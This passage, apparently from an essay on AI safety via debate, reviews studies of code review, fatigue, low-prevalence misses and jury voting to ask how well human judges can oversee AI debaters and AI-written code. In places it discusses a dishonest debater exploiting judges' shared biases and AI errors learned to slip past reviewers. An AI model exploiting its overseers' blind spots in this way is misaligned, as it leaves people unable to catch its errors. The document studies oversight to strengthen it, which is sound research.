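The size of the program had no significant effect in these models. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter once we account for speed, because the programs were all small. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, explain that the exercises in a later version of the course are meant to take an afternoon and vary little in size. We can't tell from data like this what happens when someone has to review several thousand lines.

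The effect of speed may also be smaller than it looks. The programmers chose how fast to read, and the controls for ability may not capture everything that makes a careful person both slow and accurate. Recorded review time also includes the time programmers spend correcting the defects they find, according to Vallespir and Nichols's description of the course. Suppose two people read a 100-line program at 250 lines an hour, which takes 24 minutes. One finds nothing. The other finds four defects and spends two minutes correcting each, so the review takes 32 minutes and the recorded speed is about 188 lines an hour. The second person appears to have found more defects by reading more slowly, although both read at the same speed.

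All of these programmers were reviewing their own code. They saved time because they already knew what each line was for, but people who check their own code tend to see what they expect to see. Vallespir and Nichols therefore recommend a break of between an hour and a day before the review. A debate judge has no attachment to the code but has a good deal to understand before checking anything, so 200 lines an hour may well be too fast for a judge who has never seen the program.

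The team inspections in the table did involve other people's code. Paulk had data on 162 of them from a long-running maintenance project, and the faster ones caught at least as large a share of the defects as the slower ones. He suggested that the project had so many other quality controls that a hurried inspection did little harm. This could explain why few defects reached users, but not why the fast inspections were as effective. Perhaps the teams slowed down when the code was difficult.

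### Preparation at Lucent

In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) analysed records of 340 reviews of colleagues' work at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, including 101 code reviews. They asked whether the number of defects found depended more on the amount of material or on the hours reviewers spent reading it before the meeting. Size could matter directly, because more code contains more defects, or indirectly, because people spend longer reading it. They used path analysis, a form of regression, to separate the direct and indirect effects.

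Among reviews of equally large pieces of code, one standard deviation more preparation time went with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The direct effect of size was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Larger pieces did get somewhat more preparation, with a coefficient of 0.29, so the indirect effect of size through preparation was 0.29 × 0.56, or about 0.16. Preparation also mattered more than size for specifications, while for designs the two were almost equal.

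Reviewers with more code to review therefore found few extra defects unless they also spent more time, and they spent only a little more. If the larger pieces contained more defects, as seems likely, the reviewers must have found a smaller share of them. Their situation resembles that of the invented reviewer who has one hour for 1,000 lines. But Laitenberger and colleagues knew only how many defects the reviewers found, not how many they missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from their results.

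The median piece of code reviewed at Lucent was 1,450 lines, several times Smart Bear's limit. Most reviews had three reviewers, who typically spent a combined 2 to 8 hours preparing. Even at 8 hours, three people who each read all 1,450 lines would average about 540 lines an hour. Most Lucent reviewers were therefore probably reading faster than Smart Bear recommends, and far faster than the 200 lines an hour in the training course. Extra time may have helped them more than it would help someone who already reads slowly.

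Extra preparation also helped less the more reviewers had already prepared. Laitenberger and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that reviewers tire and that the defects left after the first few hours are harder to find. A debate judge who spends twice as long on a step shouldn't expect to make half as many mistakes.

### NASA's inspection guidelines

NASA's inspection guidelines from the early 1990s recommend how many people should take part and how many pages they should cover per hour, and they recommend meetings of less than two hours. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested these recommendations on data from 2,529 inspections in 81 projects. The inspections covered requirements, designs, test plans and code. Many records were incomplete, so each comparison uses only some of the inspections.

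Inspections at the recommended page rate found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the rest. But nearly all the difference came from before 1995, when the averages were 15.6 and 7.4. From 1995 on they were 4.4 and 4.1, and the difference was not significant. Only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended rate, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier version of the analysis had found a benefit in the later data too. It disappeared when Shull and Seaman corrected the figures, after discovering that some NASA centres had recorded the total hours of everyone present as the length of the meeting.

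Inspections that kept to the page rate found more defects per page, but they took more effort and found fewer defects per hour of work. (In the report, "defect detection rate" means defects found per hour of work, not the share of defects found.) Inspections with the recommended number of participants found more defects in total, but fewer per page and per hour.

The results went against the guideline on meeting length. Inspectors found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings of more than two hours, compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. Only 36 meetings were that long, and the difference is probably because a document full of defects takes a long time to discuss. This also casts doubt on the page-rate result. NASA calculates the page rate by dividing the number of pages by the length of the meeting, so a document with many defects will seem to have been inspected slowly and carefully.

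### Less material, more time per line and better focus

A small piece could help a judge in three ways. The simplest is that it has less material, so there are fewer errors to miss. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors will miss an average of four in a piece with ten errors and 0.4 in a piece with one, even though the detection rate is the same.

The reviewer may also spend more time on each line of a small piece, which raises the detection rate. This is the benefit with the best evidence, from the training course and, less directly, from Lucent. But reviewers could get the same benefit by reading a large piece more slowly.

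Even at the same reading speed, a reviewer might notice more in a short piece because they can focus better and keep all of it in mind. Testing this would require holding the time per line fixed while varying the length of the piece, which none of these studies did. The file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues comes closest. Reviewers found one bug less often when its file came last, even though the whole change was within Smart Bear's limits. They may have lost focus, but they may also have spent less time on the last file.

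If most of the benefit comes from time per line, a debate helps the judge only if the judge takes that time. At 200 lines an hour, the 17-line binary search would take about five minutes. A judge who spends one minute on it is reading at over 1,000 lines an hour, and at that speed, according to AgileConnection, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. It would be sensible for people who run debates to set a minimum time for each decision.

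### Defects that lie between the pieces

Splitting a program into small pieces has a cost, because some defects are not in any one piece. Suppose a program contains two functions.

- `position(names, name)` looks for a name in a list and returns its place, counting from 0. If the name isn't in the list, it returns −1.
- `remove(names, i)` deletes the entry at place `i`. If `i` is negative, it counts back from the end, so −1 means the last entry.

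Functions that search a list commonly return −1 when they find nothing, and functions that delete from a list commonly treat −1 as the last item. A reviewer who sees either function alone will rightly approve it. But suppose a program deletes a customer called Zoe by running `remove(names, position(names, "Zoe"))`. If the list contains only Ann, Ben and Cat, `position` returns −1 and `remove` deletes Cat. A reviewer has to know how both functions use −1 to see the problem. If one person checks the first function and another checks the second, neither will find it, however slowly they read.

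A rough calculation shows when this cost outweighs the benefit. Suppose that splitting a program gets reviewers to slow down, and that this raises the detection rate within the pieces from 42% to 52%, as in Paulk's figures for C. Suppose also that the reviewers miss every defect that lies between pieces. If *q* is the share of defects that lie between pieces, the overall detection rate after splitting is

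0.52 × (1 − *q*).

This falls below the original 42% once *q* exceeds about 19%. The estimate assumes that someone reading the whole program would also find 42% of the defects between pieces. If they would find only 20%, because such defects are harder to spot, splitting is worthwhile until *q* reaches about a third. None of the studies above measured *q*. It must depend heavily on where the program is split, and it will tend to grow as the pieces get smaller, since five pieces can conflict in 10 pairs and ten pieces in 45.

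Vallespir and Nichols advise programmers to review no more than 200 to 300 lines at a time and to divide larger programs by class, module or procedure. But programmers on their course also review the design before they write any code, and a typical checklist for that review includes checking that the connections between parts match.

Debate can include such a check because Bob reads the whole program before choosing what to show the judge. For the bug above, he can show the two descriptions and the line that combines them side by side, which is still very little to read. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge sees a step together with the values that went into it, so the judge can see a mismatch between them.

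Ordinary arguments rarely divide neatly into steps that a judge can check separately. Alice might argue that a program is safe because it never crashes, and then that a safe program can be allowed to handle customers' card numbers. A judge who sees only one of these steps could reasonably accept it, but "safe" means something different in each. Bob can quote both steps and point out the change. If the inconsistency is spread over forty passages, he can't show it with a short excerpt, and the judge has to read all forty.

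## Fatigue, workload and rare errors

Premise 2 also includes the claim that people miss fewer errors in short sessions. Software teams usually express this as a rule that nobody should review code for more than 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch. A single debate takes much less time to read, but a judge who decides debates all day could still get tired.

### Where the 60-minute limit comes from

In its AgileConnection summary of the Cisco study, Smart Bear argues that if nobody should read more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because at a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, 400 lines take *at least* an hour, and someone reading at a careful 200 lines an hour needs two. Smart Bear adds that performance generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, but cites no study for this. It then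 treats the agreement between this figure and the one-hour limit as a sign that the Cisco results are credible.

O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, part of the 2010 book *Making Software*, is a more promising source. Its graph of defects found over time shows that people found about one every 10 minutes for the first hour, and then the rate suddenly dropped. *Modern Code Review*, a current teaching text, cites the same experiment for the claim that defect discovery falls to nearly zero after roughly an hour.

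*Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, describes an experiment on defects that are hard to find because the information needed to recognise them is spread across the program. The experiment was not about fatigue. Forty-seven students each looked for ten defects in about 200 lines of code. They found between six and seven on average, and each of the two versions of the task had one defect that nobody found.

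At one defect every 10 minutes, a typical student would have found six after an hour, with hardly any left that they could find. The curve would flatten then even if everyone stayed alert. The students who found the most defects took 71 minutes on average, and those who found the fewest took 89, so many of those still reading late in the session were probably the weaker ones. To test for fatigue, an experimenter would have to give people fresh code after an hour and compare them with people who had just started.

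In British breast cancer screening, two people read each mammogram, usually in batches and in the same order. If readers tire, both will be at their worst on the same women's images. In a trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), the second reader went through some batches in the opposite order, so that one reader would be fresh where the other was tired. Among about 1.2 million women, readers detected cancer in 0.88% when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. A batch held only about 30 cases, though, so the trial is evidence against a rapid decline but not against fatigue over a whole day.

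### Watching for a signal

The idea that attention fades comes largely from experiments on vigilance, or watching for something that seldom happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth designed the best-known test after the Royal Air Force asked how long radar operators could usefully watch for submarines. In the test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key.

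People watching Mackworth's clock missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it came within the first hour, so if reading code were like watching the clock, a 60-minute limit would come too late to prevent it. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't get worse.

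A detection rate can fall because people become less able to detect errors or less ready to report them, and signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (Parasuraman, 1979) found that ability declined over time only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In slower or simpler tasks, detection fell mostly because people became less ready to report.

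Reading code is different from watching Mackworth's clock. A double jump is over in a moment, but code stays on the screen and the reviewer can go back to it. Mackworth's participants had nothing to do between signals, while a reviewer is always working to understand the program and can slow down or take a break. Judging a debate is even less like the clock test, because Bob tells the judge when there is something to look at and where. After many debates, a judge might lose the patience to work through Bob's example, and vigilance experiments don't measure that.

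Factory inspection is somewhat closer, since an inspector can usually pick up an item and study it. In Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. The 85% is better than most code reviewers manage, and the 35% is a real false alarm rate, unlike the figures from code review. It suggests that people who know an experimenter is looking for defects may catch more of them partly by rejecting more items, good and bad.

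People may also be bad at noticing how hard they are working. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs with or without an AI chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button. Slower responses indicate a heavier mental load. Students with the chatbot responded 11.2% more slowly but rated their workload the same. Nearly everyone understood the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra load leads to mistakes. The result is still a reason not to rely on judges' own sense of when they need a break.

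### Files at the end of the list

Attention can also decline within a single review. In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 61% of developers found the discount bug when its file came first and 36% when it came last. The software recorded the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

People spent 29% less time on the last file, so at least part of the effect may come from less time rather than from tiredness. Most participants said afterwards that the position of the bugs had made no difference to them, so a team that wants even coverage probably can't rely on reviewers to notice that they are speeding up.

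Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 proposed changes on GitHub. Later bug fixes touched 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The gap is small, and the measure is rough. More than half of all files turn up in a later bug fix, so appearing in one is weak evidence that a reviewer missed something. The comparison also mixes position with size, because only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file.

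Their clearest result is that each extra file in a change lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This may be because reviewers comment most on the files that are already in the worst state.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Coding agents, AI systems that write code changes and submit them for review, have greatly increased the amount of code waiting for a reviewer. Reviewing this code is the closest thing to a field test of people overseeing AI work at scale, and several 2026 studies have used records of these reviews.

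*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures are less alarming when compared with those for human authors. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the changes written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. About 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human work. The count of unreviewed changes also includes any that a maintainer read and approved silently. Duma and colleagues draw no conclusion about how well people reviewed.

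The trend over time is in dispute. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes during 2025. These reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

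Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning people looked less carefully after a run of good experiences. But they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved during 2025, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also have approved more and found less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a rise in approval of 6.1 percentage points, almost the same as Yu and colleagues' figure, and the two papers may well be based on largely the same reviews.

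Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% typical of human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse with reasonable changes to the analysis. For 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had given the agent the task, and it isn't obvious whether to count that developer as a reviewer or as the author.

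The most detailed figures come from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The volume of changes had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

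The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI review tools took over much of the work. The share of all changes that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, but the share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%. Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment therefore rose from about 56% to about 70%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

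None of these studies timed how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues found that the wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but presumably most of that was time in a queue. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

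He and colleagues came closest to measuring missed defects. The share of changes that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers don't undo or fix a defect that nobody has noticed, so the number of misses could have risen a good deal without affecting either measure.

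| Study of code review | What it measured | Missed defects? |
|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Whether developers found two planted bugs | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Comments, and files in later bug fixes | Only indirectly |
| Duma and colleagues | Who reviewed and what kind of comment they wrote | No, activity only |
| Yu and colleagues | Approvals, comments and waiting time | No, activity only |
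| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged changes without human review | No, activity only |
| He and colleagues | Load, reviews, reversals and follow-up fixes | Only indirectly |

### When errors are rare

The rarity of errors, rather than workload, could explain rising approval. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked participants to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures in which they saw nothing.

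Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses happened because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again before they could stop themselves. Most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that, with harder pictures, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

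The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that cancer was common in the set, they missed 12%. Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists in an earlier laboratory study, but they measured how well radiologists could tell diseased from healthy cases. Prevalence seems mainly to affect how much evidence people want before they report something.

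Signal detection theory explains why people would want more. Suppose the evidence in each case is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, with a higher average if there is an error, and that the judge reports an error when the number passes a threshold. When half of the cases contain an error, this judge catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, which puts the two averages 2.56 standard deviations apart. If a share *p* of cases contain an error, the judge will be right most often with a threshold that lies

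ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / 2.56

standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages. The table shows what happens if the judge adjusts the threshold in this way.

| Cases with an error | Errors caught | Sound work wrongly rejected | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.1% | 99% |

In the last row, the judge is right 99% of the time but misses 70% of the errors, without being tired or careless. Wolfe's participants shifted much less than this, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. There seems to be no comparable experiment on reading code or judging debates.

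This is a problem for debate because training is supposed to make errors rare. As Alice becomes more honest, the judge learns that Bob's objections are usually baseless, and Bob finds it harder to convince the judge. The few false claims Alice still makes are therefore more likely to succeed. In most debate experiments, half of the answers are wrong, so those experiments won't reveal this problem.

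One way to reduce it is to let Bob concede. Suppose Alice is wrong in 100 cases out of 10,000, and Bob objects in all of those and in 5% of the rest. The judge then hears 595 debates, and Alice is wrong in about 17% of them rather than 1%. This only works if Bob has a reason to concede when Alice is right, which a debater rewarded purely for winning doesn't have.

### Planting known errors

Another remedy is to make errors less rare by planting some. Airports already do this with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

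The best evidence for the method comes from *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues. Several attempts to get people to lower their threshold failed. Participants did lower it when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and told them after each picture whether they had been right. They kept the lower threshold for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This suggests that planted errors should come with immediate feedback.

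Suppose a judge has 1,000 pieces of work to check, of which 10 are faulty. Planting 100 more faulty pieces would raise the faulty share to 10%. In the model above, the judge would catch about 66% of the real errors instead of 30%, but would wrongly reject about 16 sound pieces instead of 1. Raising the share to 50% would take 980 planted pieces and nearly double the judge's work.

Planted errors also show how good the judge is at catching errors. If the judge catches 66 of the 100 planted errors, the true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 75%. None of the studies of AI-written code had this information, and a company could collect it fairly cheaply.

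The organisers of a debate can plant an error by having Alice defend an answer they know is wrong. The feedback afterwards might even correct some systematic errors. A judge who approves the binary search, and then learns about the limit on line 6, will probably look for that limit next time. According to Fregnan and colleagues, Spadini and colleagues found something similar in an earlier code review experiment, where a visible comment about one bug reminded reviewers to look for a kind of bug they usually ignored and didn't make them overlook others. But the organisers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, and a judge's score on those may be a poor guide to how well the judge catches subtler errors that an AI has learned to get past reviewers.

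## Whether several reviewers catch what one misses

One way to catch missed errors is to have a second person check the same work. How much this helps depends mostly on whether both people tend to miss the same errors.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers finds 60% of the defects in a program, and one reviewer's success with a defect has no bearing on the other's. The first misses 40%, and the second misses 40% of those, which leaves 16%. Together they find 84%. In general, *n* independent reviewers who each have a detection rate of *d* find a share of

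1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Now suppose a quarter of the defects are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because nobody on the team knows about the limit that broke the binary search. Suppose also that each reviewer finds 80% of the rest. Each still finds 60% of the total, so measuring the reviewers one at a time would show no difference. But two together find only 72%, and no number of them can find more than 75%.

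| Reviewers | Independent misses | A quarter of defects invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

Capture-recapture wouldn't alert the team to the problem. With 100 defects, each reviewer would find 60 and they would have 48 in common, so the method would estimate a total of 75. The pair would think they had missed 3 defects when they had missed 28.

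This can happen even when no defect is completely invisible. Two reviewers who each find half of a program's defects would together find 75% if their misses were independent. In the earlier example of 20 obvious and 20 subtle defects, they would find only 59%.

### The Lucent experiment

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the number of reviewers on a real project at Lucent, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. The experiment covered 88 inspections of pieces of code averaging about 300 lines, over 18 months. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect it and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. They also picked the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

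Overall, these choices had no significant effect on the number of defects found per thousand lines. Single reviewers found fewer than pairs, but the researchers dropped that option as ineffective after only seven inspections. Pairs found as many defects as teams of four. Two separate pairs did no better than one pair or one team of four, although four reviewers took considerably more working hours than two.

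Defects that no reviewer could see can't easily explain this. If reviewers could find only a few obvious defects, their lists should have overlapped, but typically no defect appeared on more than one list. When two independent reviewers each find 60% of defects, both find about 43% of the defects that either one finds. The Lucent reviewers must each have found much less than 60%, or looked for different kinds of defect. In either case, a third and fourth reviewer should have found a good many more defects.

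Porter and colleagues looked for where the advantage disappeared. While preparing, each member of a four-person team found as many defects as each member of a pair, and teammates' findings overlapped no more than in pairs. But the larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at their meetings, and the researchers suspect that some of those were real defects.

Chance could also explain the result. Only 13 inspections used a team of four, and a typical piece of code yielded about four defects (the median was 12 per thousand lines), so a few unusually good or bad pieces could hide a real benefit. The researchers also couldn't calculate detection rates. The experiment is a reason not to assume that four reviewers find twice as much as two, but it is weak evidence that the extra two find nothing.

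### What meetings add

According to Porter and colleagues, Votta's study of 50 design inspections found that only about 5% of defects first came up at the team's meeting, although many people used to believe that teams found most defects by discussing the code together. An experiment with graduate students gave similar results. In that experiment, the defects gained at meetings were cancelled out by "meeting losses", which are defects that someone had found while preparing but that never reached the team's final list.

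Other figures are much higher. Humphrey reported about 25%, and the figure in the Lucent experiment was 30%. Porter and colleagues suggest that design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly than code reviewers, or that larger teams leave less to be found at the meeting. In the Lucent experiment, one reviewer talked the others through the code, so everyone went over it a second time. They might have found as much by rereading it alone, so even the 30% doesn't show that discussion helps.

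Meetings seem more clearly useful for removing false alarms. About half of the points that individual Lucent reviewers noted while preparing were false alarms, compared with 22% of the points that teams recorded at their meetings (the same 22% that Siy and Votta reported). A debate judge has the similar job of deciding which of Bob's objections are sound.

### Double-checking in medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of them independently. In over 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose the first had worked out.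 Among doses that required a double-check, those that received one did not have a significantly lower error rate than those that didn't.

Hardly any of the checks were independent, so this is weak evidence about independent checking. It does show how easily a second check can turn into a confirmation of the first. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, but those nurses may also have been more careful in other ways.

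Breast cancer screening gives a more encouraging result. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues examined a year of records from about 800,000 women in England. The first reader missed 9% of the cancers that screening detected, and the second reader caught them. The first reader wanted to recall 4.8% of the women for further tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.2%. After further review of the cases where the readers disagreed, the screening centres recalled only 4.1% of the women. Using two readers and reviewing their disagreements therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone, with fewer false alarms.

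We can't tell from the 9% how independent the readers were. We would expect that figure from two independent readers who each miss about 10% of cancers, but it could also come from readers who miss many more and tend to miss the same ones, because the count excludes cancers that both missed.

### Any objection or a majority

In code review, usually only one reviewer needs to find a real defect. But a debate has to end in a single verdict, so several judges need a rule for combining their opinions. The checker in the first invented example caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected one sound program in 15. The table shows how well independent judges with those same rates would do under two rules.

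| Rule | Errors caught | Sound work wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 60% | 6.7% |
| Two judges, reject if either objects | 84% | 12.9% |
| Three judges, majority decides | 65% | 1.3% |

Rejecting work whenever any judge objects catches far more errors but nearly doubles the false alarms. A majority vote removes most of the false alarms but barely reduces misses. If each judge caught only 38% of errors, the rate in Myers's inspection experiment, a majority of three would catch fewer, about 32%.

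The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains why. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and it makes two assumptions:

- Each voter is more likely than not to be right. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) calls such voters "competent".
- The voters make their mistakes independently.

If both hold, adding voters two at a time makes the majority more and more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

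3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three voters judge independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.6, their majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98%. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At *p* = 0.4, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

Judges can satisfy the first assumption on average but fail it on particular questions. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right on each of 80 ordinary questions and a 30% chance on each of 20 misleading ones. A single judge would get 70% of the questions right. The table shows what happens when several such judges vote independently on each question.

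| Judges | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 80% |

On the misleading questions, in the middle column, nine judges voting together are right a third as often as one judge, even though voting looks effective in the last column. The middle column may matter more if a dishonest debater can choose what the debate is about.

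The formal model in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore requires a debate protocol to be robust to judges' systematic errors as well as their random ones.

### Judges with the same blind spots

The clearest measurements of how much judges' errors overlap come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

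All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when independence would predict fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. To express the overlap as a number, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. However many judges join the panel, the figure can't rise above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped either.

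*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar result when AI models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

People's mistakes seem to overlap less. Kohli roughly estimates that human panels were worth about four to six independent judges on the same kinds of question. But these tests defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 people had said. If most people misjudge a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as correct, so this comparison can't detect the shared errors that would lead a human jury to the wrong answer.

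### Juries for debates

In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed that a jury of people oversee debates instead of a single judge. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, called this a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors. A jury helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their votes can amplify the error when they share a bias.

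*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives a possible example of a shared bias. Excluding eight judges who based their verdicts on inconsistencies, 119 of 188 judges (63%) sided with the debater whose argument exploited a cognitive bias. If every judge had a 63% chance of siding with that debater in every debate, a majority of three judges would side with that debater 69% of the time, even if they voted independently.

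Carro and colleagues tested voting on debates about unfamiliar technologies. Each judge, working alone, chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The researchers afterwards sorted the answers of judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the second figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

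The rise of 19 percentage points is mostly the effect of reading the debate, which also made individual judges more accurate. The effect of voting is the difference between groups and individuals. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it, so voting seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points before the debate and raised it by about 4 after it. This fits the theorem, which predicts that a majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will be right about 63% of the time. But 72 groups are too few to establish differences this small, and the groups used only two-thirds of the individuals' answers.

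Carro and colleagues also recorded people's general beliefs about each technology, such as whether anyone had managed to develop supersonic aircraft. After the debate, individuals who had started with the true belief were right about 70% of the time, and those who had started with the false one about 44%. Majority votes were right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true belief, and 42% of the time where most had started with the false one. Voting improved accuracy only in the first kind of group, much as Voudouris warned.

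Some participants also discussed the debate in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. About 5% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and about as many switched the other way.

Hedden gives a theoretical reason to be wary of discussion as well, arguing in *Should Juries Deliberate?* that trial juries shouldn't deliberate, partly because talking destroys the independence that the benefits of voting depend on. Carro and colleagues saw something like this when they had copies of one AI model, some told to hold a false belief, deliberate in groups of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, copies in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

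Panels of seven AI judges, drawn from five different models and given different personas, did better, and deliberation raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of diverse human juries for debates. For now, it would be sensible to choose jurors with different backgrounds and record their votes before they talk.

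## Searching for a flaw and judging a flaw someone else points out

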